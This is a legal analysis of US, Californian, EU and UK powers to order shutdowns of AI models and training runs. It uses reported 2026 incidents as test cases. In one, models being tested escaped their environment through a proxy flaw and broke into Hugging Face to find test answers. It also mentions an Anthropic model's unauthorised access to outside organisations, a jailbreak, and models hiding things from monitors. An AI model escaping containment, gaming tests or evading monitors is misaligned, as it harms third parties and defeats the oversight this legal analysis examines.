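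The definition of a covered company is also ambiguous. The company must offer "such technology" to others and earn $500 million from it. If "such technology" means the particular model, an unreleased model can never bring its developer under the bill. If it means covered technology in general, OpenAI would come under the bill through the models it already sells, and an order could also reach its unreleased ones. A court would probably prefer the broader reading, because under the narrow one even a newly released model would not count until it had earned $500 million in a previous year. But the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), makes the broader reading harder to defend, because it describes the bill as a response to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails. On either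 reading, the bill would not cover a new company that had trained a frontier model but sold nothing.

The hardest condition to meet during a training run is that a covered incident must already have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The company's staff mostly test the saved copies of a half-trained model, so almost anything alarming they see will happen in a test. It would be a covered incident if they also used a saved copy for real work and it hid something from the monitoring system, but not if officials merely expected the finished model to be dangerous. The press release describes a broader power than the draft does, covering any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

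The Secretary could widen the definitions of covered companies and technology by regulation, within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The wider definitions might cover new laboratories and partly trained models, but only Congress could change the definition of a covered incident.

### Two incidents that the bill might not cover

The sponsors say that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, but it doesn't fit either case well.

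The Hugging Face breach began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with their normal restrictions reduced. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server that fetches software from outside. They then reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to the test, gaining access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

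OpenAI could argue that all of this was structured testing and so not a covered incident. The government could reply that the test ended when the models left the environment OpenAI had built for it, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. The draft's definition of red-teaming supports the government, because it requires "a controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define and which might not require a controlled environment.

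The government seems to have the better argument. The exclusion makes sense as a way to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely without triggering a federal order each time they succeed, and that reason does not cover break-ins at other companies. But a judge would have to settle the point during an emergency. The sponsors may not have considered this situation, since their draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. They could fix the problem by adding that the exclusion ends once the system acts outside its test environment.

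The Fable case is a worse fit. According to the press release, Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. But the government's public concern was that people would use Fable for cyberattacks, and most of the incidents the bill defines involve a model that acts against its developer's or operator's wishes. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards, which looks like red-teaming, and nobody had shown that an attacker had used that method to cause deaths or $100 million of damage. Officials could have argued that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but the definition fits a model that acts on its own much better than one that obeys a malicious user. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick might well have used export controls anyway.

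### California returns to the kill switch

Newsom changed his position after the containment failures of 2026. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules within two months, including a way to require a kill switch. Some of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

Governor Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop shutdown protocols and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 lacked this power, so the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge before anything stopped. Under the new proposal, the company would have to stop first and could challenge the order afterwards.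 Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Officials would presumably have to ask the company first, though this need not take long.

The recommendations cover more of the development process than the federal bill does. Independent testers would examine models during and after training, so officials might have evidence about an unfinished model before deciding whether to stop it. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would restrict work inside the company long before any release, though it might not affect a training run designed by human researchers.

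Much would depend on the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories (Johnson, reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). The expert panel behind the recommendations therefore suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. The panel also wanted companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

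None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Until a bill passes, California must go to court, as its attorney general did that same week when he sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. Opponents could also argue that federal law overrides a state shutdown law.

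### What counts as an emergency?

Bureau of AI criticises the California recommendations for leaving "emergency" undefined. It makes the same complaint about Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer's November outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Neither summary states what evidence would justify a shutdown, so whoever held the power would have to decide under pressure. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen argued more broadly in October that it remained dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

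Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" and that his bill supplies them. The bill names the official, the incidents and the route of appeal. Its sponsors say the response must match the severity of the incident, so a minor case should lead to slowing the model or blocking a few accounts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, praised the sponsors for dealing with the question "before a crisis forces" it.

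But the bill's triggers set very different thresholds. One requires ten deaths or $100 million of damage, so a shutdown under it would come late. Another requires only that a model conceal something, however trivial, from a monitoring mechanism. Models have done this often enough in tests that they will probably do it in ordinary use too. The Secretary could then choose from many minor incidents to justify a shutdown, and the company's main protection would be the proportionality requirement.

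Broad triggers are common in American safety law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor immediately in the public interest, a test hardly more precise than "serious and immediate danger". But the commission has its own inspectors and decades of earlier decisions that show companies what to expect, and a new AI shutdown power would start with neither. Legislators could make up for some of that lack by listing observable triggers in the statute. Bureau of AI advises companies to list such triggers in their own emergency plans, and its first example is a model acting outside its test environment.

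## What can the European Commission order under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market, a power that American legislators are still drafting. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and the Commission does not need to find an export, a foreign threat or a defence need before using this power. It has had the power since 2 August 2026, a year after companies' duties under the Act began. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (PPC Land, 2026), but few of those are still frontier models.

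The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of the supervision. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

### Asking questions and testing the model

The first formal step is a request for information under *Article 91* (European Commission's online edition of the Act). The Commission can demand the documents that a provider (the company that develops the model) must already keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, but it does not have to suspect any danger.

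If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety or society that stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). This second ground applies only to systemic-risk models, and the Act presumes that a model is one if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office does not have to show beforehand that the risk is real, because the evaluation is meant to establish that. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts will often prompt such an evaluation. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its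 provider, through a channel that the European Commission opened on 31 July (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates models. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the testers did. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to an earlier draft because employees' access differs between companies and because providers could not contest the terms before complying. The final text still refers to employees' access, but requires the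 access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

### Comply, mitigate or withdraw

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures that could halt a model's release or service. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, so these requests work much like orders.

The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. This is of little use against a dangerous model because it doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can also ask for mitigation measures, such as stronger safeguards, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. All three kinds of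 request must be "necessary and appropriate". This is the only condition for the third kind, which requires neither an evaluation nor a finding of systemic risk.

The Commission therefore has to do more before it can request better safeguards than before it can request the model's withdrawal from the market. Judges would probably limit the effect of this oddity, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. A provider could argue that it was disproportionate to withdraw a model that a new filter would have made safe.

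Before making any request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department in June was similar in substance, since Anthropic got its models back in return for commitments, but the Commission would have to record such a deal in a formal decision.

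### Hearings and urgent measures

The provider normally has a right to be heard first. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that the Act borrows this right from the EU's general law on unsafe products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), officials must give a company at least 10 working days to comment before they take a measure, and must state the exact grounds for it. Lutnick's June letter gave little reasoning and would have had trouble meeting that standard. If the matter is too urgent for a hearing, officials can act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

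The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only if it wants to fine a provider. It can request information, evaluate a model or ask for its withdrawal without them. Before imposing a fine, it sends the provider preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The March draft allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file.

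The draft also let the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, and the final text keeps this clause. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can urgently prevent a model "from being made available on the market" if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence so far points to an infringement but doesn't yet prove one.

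This clause is open to legal challenge. Parliament and the member states wrote the AI Act, but the Commission wrote the implementing regulation, and under the EU treaties an implementing act may not add to the law it implements. The Commission cited two provisions as its authority. One allows it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and the other allows arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither mentions interim measures, whereas in competition law the legislature expressly gave the Commission the power to order them. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it request a withdrawal and that Article 5(3) only describes how to do so urgently. That is a reasonable reply, but if the Act already grants this power, it would be safer to base an urgent order on Article 93 of the Act and rely on the urgency exception to the hearing.

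### Powers over the app

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new version of *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot app (the system) with the company's model running inside it. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and some used by police, courts and banks.

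The AI Office's powers over such a system are stronger than its powers over the model. Under the new Article 75a (*Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, ai-act-law.eu), it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection, with police help if the company resists. The article also gives the AI Office the powers that national inspectors have over unsafe products. According to the product-safety text on EUR-Lex (2024), these include ordering a company to withdraw a product, destroy it or make it inoperable. If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, officials can have internet companies restrict access to a website. They could use this power against a foreign provider that ignored them.

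But the AI Office has these powers to enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. Many of those rules cover particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so a general chatbot might comply with all of them even if the model inside it was dangerous. Officials would then have to use their powers over the model instead.

### A dangerous model on a Monday

Suppose an American company has released a systemic-risk model in Europe. Researchers then show the AI Office that the model will guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards repeatedly fail.

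The AI Office can call the company that day and ask it to suspend the model, as US officials did with Anthropic. It can also send a request for information. The Act sets no minimum time for an answer, but deadlines start only on the next working day, so a company given 24 hours would have until Tuesday evening.

If the company refuses to suspend the model, the Commission could ask it later that week to withdraw the model. The commissioners take formal decisions together, but they can approve an urgent text in writing without meeting. They would have to explain why withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, and why the danger was too urgent to hold a hearing first. The researchers' demonstration might well be enough to justify this, particularly if the AI Office's staff had repeated it. The company would make its case afterwards.

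An interim measure under Article 5(3) could be just as quick, but the Commission would also have to point to an apparent infringement. A model can be dangerous even though its provider followed the rules, for instance because researchers found a new way past its safeguards. The Commission would argue that the failure shows the provider did not adequately reduce the risk, and the provider would respond with the results of the tests it ran before release.

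Without the urgency exception, the process takes longer. If the Commission sent its proposed measure to the company on a Monday, the 10 working days would end on the Monday two weeks later, and it could request the withdrawal on the Tuesday. If it wanted stronger safeguards instead, it would first have to consult the AI Board, get access to the model and finish an evaluation. The company would probably agree to the safeguards long before the Commission had finished these steps.

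### Fines and the courts

If the company kept the model on the market, the Commission could fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, but only €15 million for a new laboratory with almost no revenue, a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model.

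Enforcement is another reason to prefer Article 93. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request under Article 93, but disobeying an interim measure is not listed as a ground for a fine. If a company disobeyed an interim measure under Article 5(3), the Commission could fine it only for the underlying infringement, which the Commission would have to prove.

In the Monday example, the company would have 21 days to reply, so it could not be fined until about a month later. The real delay would probably be much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. The fine for a model is also a single sum, so a company might decide to pay it and carry on. For apps, the AI Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover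 for each day of defiance, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*. For the company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €5.5 million a day.

The EU courts in Luxembourg can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider has roughly two months to challenge a decision at the General Court, and must obey it in the meantime unless the court's president suspends it. To get a suspension, the provider must show that it has a serious legal argument and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The president weighs that harm against the public interest. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable, because the company can claim damages later.

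Two older cases suggest whether a court might suspend a Commission order. In July 2001 the Commission used its interim powers in competition law to make IMS Health, an American data company, license its method of organising German drug-sales figures to rivals. The court's president suspended the order within six weeks. In 1999 the president refused to suspend an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because public health outweighed the losses of its maker, Pfizer. An order to withdraw a model that helps people grow viruses looks much more like the second case. The court would be more likely to suspend it if the Commission's evidence were weak or if the Commission relied only on Article 5(3).

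### How usable are these powers?

The AI Office has few staff for its workload. It had roughly 125 in 2025, many of them working on research funding and industrial policy, and the July amendment then made it responsible for supervising apps as well. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European consumer group BEUC welcomed the wider powers on condition that enough resources came with them, warning that "one bottleneck should not replace another". The Commission can hire outside experts and can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. But it must review each expert's ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for a company that develops them.

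Officials also depend heavily on what providers tell them. Providers write the documentation, run most of the tests and notify the Commission that they are developing a systemic-risk model. An evaluation can correct for this, but it takes time, and officials cannot order one for every model. In an emergency, the best evidence might come from outsiders, as it did when Amazon found the Fable jailbreak.

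Most of the companies concerned are American, so a withdrawal could also start a trade dispute. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The same month, the US Trade Representative threatened European companies with fees and restrictions over the EU's digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral among them. The Commission had fined X despite similar earlier threats, so such pressure does not always work. US pressure would probably matter less in an emergency, when the US government might be worried about the same model, than in a dispute over whether a company had tested its model properly.

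A withdrawal would cover only the EU, even if everyone obeyed it. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it on the Union market, so the company could keep serving it from the same data centre to customers in the United States or India. Companies routinely block access by region, and they have often launched AI products elsewhere before bringing them to Europe. Europeans would lose access to the model but could still be attacked by people using it in other countries. If the company had published the weights, copies would also keep running inside the EU.

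An order to mitigate a model's risks could have wider effects than an order to withdraw it, since a provider that builds a better safeguard for Europe has little reason to leave it out elsewhere. Neither order would stop the provider from training its next model, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

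## Can European law reach the training of a model as well as its sale?

The AI Act places some duties on developers while they train a model, but none of its provisions clearly lets the Commission order them to stop training. Data-protection regulators have intervened in training more directly, though only by restricting the data that companies may use.

### The research exclusions

Article 2(8) of the AI Act is the main obstacle to a European halt. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, which can include the developer's own use in the Union. A training run before any release or use appears to be the kind of work this exclusion was meant to protect.

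Other parts of the Act support that reading. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers' duties apply once their models are on the market. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall models that are already available.

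Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion has no time limit, but few frontier models would qualify. The Act does not define scientific research, though Recital 25 contrasts it with research aimed at a product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from an AI safety organisation, borrows from EU chemicals law to suggest that the term means small-scale work under controlled conditions. Its examples include a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. The Commission could choose a broader meaning, but a company that intends to sell its model, or build products with it, would still have more than one purpose. Developers will therefore rely mainly on Article 2(8), which depends on timing rather than motive.

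### Duties that begin during training

The AI Act appears to reach training through Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model passes 10^25 operations, or when it becomes known that the model will. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass that threshold on the third day of a run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further and say that providers should estimate the total before the main run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. The Commission may therefore know about a three-month run almost from the beginning.

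Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. According to Recital 114, they should do this throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission considers that the lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. It expects providers to assess risks continuously from then on, and more thoroughly before key decisions. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission had accepted in an earlier question-and-answer paper that some duties concern the development stage.

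The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to a duty to stop. Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. But each developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and breaking the Code does not automatically break the Act. The Commission would have to show that the company had also failed in its duties under Article 55.

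One way to reconcile these duties with Article 2(8) is to apply them retrospectively. A company that wants to sell a model in Europe must have trained it with proper care, and if it didn't, the Commission can punish it after the release. Another is to treat the duties as exceptions to the exclusion, so that they bind the company during the training run. That seems right for notification, because otherwise the words about a threshold that a model "will" meet would have little effect, but it is less certain for risk reduction. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

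Even on the second answer, the Commission would need a power to stop the run. It could try to evaluate a saved copy of the model, find a serious systemic risk and then request a pause in training as a "mitigation measure" under Article 93. Nobody has tried this. The provider would reply that the legislature expressly allowed the Commission to withdraw models and would have mentioned training if it had wanted to cover that too. Training might also finish before the evaluation does.

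### When staff use an unreleased model

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act often covers a developer's own use of a model before release. A developer that gives staff in the Union an AI system to work with has arguably put that system into service for its own use. Those staff, or the company itself, may also count as "deployers", which the Act defines as people or organisations that use an AI system under their authority. On this reading, the Act also applies when a company runs a system abroad and people in the Union use its output, for example when an American office sends a model's research results to colleagues in Dublin.

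These arguments work better for systems than for models. Article 2(1) covers companies that put *systems* into service, but it covers general-purpose *models* only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Developers normally add tools, permissions and other software to a model before their staff use it for serious work, so the model will usually be part of a system.

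Under an exception in the same recital, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's chatbot probably does not qualify, because its work is essential to providing the chatbot. It is less clear whether the exception covers a model that only runs experiments for the next model, which is the internal use that worries many safety researchers most.

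Pistillo accepts that the question is open. A court might be reluctant to rely on a recital to extend the phrase "placing on the market" to a product that no customer can obtain. But the Commission's guidelines give his reading some support, because they list some uses for internal processes as examples of placing a model on the market.

Internal use could also bring the rest of a training run under the Act. Suppose engineers in Dublin start using a saved copy for ordinary coding work after the first month of a three-month run. If that counts as placing the model on the market, Article 2(8) no longer excludes later work on it, because the exclusion covers only earlier work. The Commission treats all development after the start of the main run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the remaining two months of training would fall under the Act. A developer could avoid this quite easily by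 giving only testers access to the saved copies.

### A model trained abroad and never sold in Europe

Most of these rules would not apply to an American company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in the Union. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so the company would not be the model's provider and would have no duty to notify the Commission of it or to reduce its risks. The Commission's advice to notify before training starts makes sense only for a company that expects to sell in Europe. If Pistillo's arguments are right, the Act could still cover the model if staff in the Union used it or its output, but the company could end their access.

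A company that already sells other models in Europe is easier to pressure because it must have a representative in the Union and has European revenue to lose. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". However, these powers concern the models on the market, and a new pre-training run generally creates a new model, so the company does not have to treat its next model as covered just because its last one was.

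An earlier model could matter more in two ways. If the company further trains a model it already sells, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so the duties continue. If the company uses a released model to help design or train its successor, the Commission could examine that use as a risk of the released model. Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the possible systemic risks. The Commission might then ask for limits on how the old model is used to develop the new one, though human researchers could continue the training run.

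### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The containment failures of 2026 are the first real test of these arguments. They include OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If the Act does not cover internal-only models, the Commission may have no case about this model.

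Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before the Commission could enforce the rules, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex (2026) reports that more than 30 companies around the world received one.

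OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models that had escaped control.

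*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

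Some lawyers think the Commission will lose on Article 2(8), the Act's exclusion for testing, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the two companies' testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This goes further than Pistillo, who accepts that testing before internal deployment falls outside the Act. If every test counted as placing a model on the market, the exclusion would cover almost nothing.

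The Commission could also rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a closed environment. A judge would have to decide whether such a test becomes real-world testing when the agent gets out by accident.

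The Commission's best argument may concern models that were already on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's tests, was on the European market when OpenAI tested it, the exclusion would not cover the tests of that model, and the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of running it with its normal restrictions reduced. The same would apply to Anthropic if the Claude model in its tests was already on the market.

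Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exclusion soon. He said the Act would need updating if the broad reading is correct. He finds the promise to judge case by case inadequate because companies cannot plan around it.

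If the Commission established that European law covers training, it would have grounds for a fine and perhaps for demanding better containment, but it is not clear that it could end a training run. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that fines were the "height" of the AI Office's powers and that it could not restrict models from the European market. That is too pessimistic about released models, because Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw them. It is a fair description of the Commission's powers over unreleased models, which are not yet on the market to be withdrawn.

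### Orders to stop using personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, has no exemption for work done before a model is released. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs people's privacy. Collecting people's posts and training a model on them both count as processing. Under Article 58, a national regulator can ban processing temporarily or permanently, and a company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

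Italy's regulator used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ordering OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The regulator said OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of data to train its models, had not told people about it, produced inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. At the time OpenAI had no EU headquarters, so the Italian regulator could act alone. The regulator did not require OpenAI to delete its models or stop developing new ones.

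The Irish Data Protection Commission acted against training more directly in August 2024. X had been using its European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and many of those users had not yet been able to opt out. The regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to suspend, restrict or prohibit this. It applied for the first time under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which covers cases with an urgent need to protect people's rights. On 8 August, within days of the application, X promised the court that it would stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made the promise permanent in September and the case ended, so the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. Grok's developer, xAI, released Grok-2 five days after X's first promise.

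Meta planned to start training on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024, but on 14 June it agreed to wait at the Irish regulator's request. The request was not a binding order, so Meta could have gone ahead at any time without breaching one. In July, during the pause, it released its largest Llama model yet. It went ahead with the European posts in May 2025, after a pause of about eleven months, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. A consumer group sought an injunction, but on 23 May a court in Cologne refused it, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on a legitimate interest.

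In all three cases, the regulators objected to how the company had obtained or used people's data. Their objections mostly disappeared once the company changed its notices, gave people a way to object or left out the disputed data, however capable the resulting model was. A company could also keep training on other data in the meantime, as the releases of Grok-2 and Llama show.

The regulators have since claimed a stronger power, to order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. They set this out in a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, and limited it to cases where erasing part of the data is not possible and the order is proportionate. Such an order could cover saved copies of a half-trained model. It would still have to be a response to the unlawful processing, and a court would expect the regulator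 to try milder measures first.

A European regulator might be able to use the GDPR to halt an American training run. The regulation can apply to a company outside the Union if its processing relates to offering services to people there or monitoring their behaviour, so a developer with European customers may well be covered. A same-day ban on using Europeans' data could be very disruptive, because text collected from the web seldom records where its author lives. The developer might need weeks to filter the data, and in the meantime it might have to pause the run or go back to an earlier copy of the model.

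That would be close to a halt in practice, but a fragile one. The Irish regulator leads on cases against companies with their main EU base in Ireland, and another country's regulator can normally act alone only in an emergency, for up to three months and within its own territory. A developer that trained on licensed or machine-generated text containing no personal data would not be covered. If officials had really acted because they feared the model would escape, the company could argue that they had used a privacy power for a purpose the law does not allow.

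## What powers do the United Kingdom and China have?

British ministers have no power designed to stop AI development, but an emergency law from 2004 might let them stop a training run in Britain for a month. China's written rules on AI mostly apply once a service opens to the public. Chinese officials can also stop a company without using those rules, because the state has so much informal influence over it.

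### Emergency regulations in Britain

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary law before Parliament has voted on it. The King normally makes these emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisition property and ban particular activities. A minister could therefore immediately ban a training run in a British data centre, without having to establish an export, a sale or a military need for the chips.

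First, there must be an emergency, which the Act defines as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, illness, damage to property, and disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. The event can happen abroad.

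The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers can use emergency regulations even if another law gives them the power they want, where relying on that law would risk serious delay. The minister must also declare that the regulations are in proportion to the emergency and compatible with human rights.

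In the test case, the hardest condition to meet would be that an emergency is "about to occur". If the half-trained model had broken out of a test and was attacking hospital networks, a minister could easily show an emergency. If officials only expected the finished model to be capable of such attacks, the company could argue that any emergency was at least two months away. The minister might reply that the saved copies were already dangerous because someone could steal them at any time, but that argument would be more convincing with evidence of an actual plot. Proportionality would be easier to show, at least for a ban on one training run while experts test its saved copies.

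Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after ministers made them. The government can then make new regulations, but it must meet all the conditions again. Unless it does so, a developer stopped one month into a three-month training run could restart on the 31st day.

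The regulations cannot impose more than three months in prison for disobedience. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they closed much of the economy under public health law, so a judge would have very little precedent.

### Acquisitions and data centres

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block, unwind or attach conditions to an acquisition that threatens national security. Anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI, must get approval first. Ministers can also examine deals for assets such as source code. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and they could also stop a developer from selling its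 model weights.

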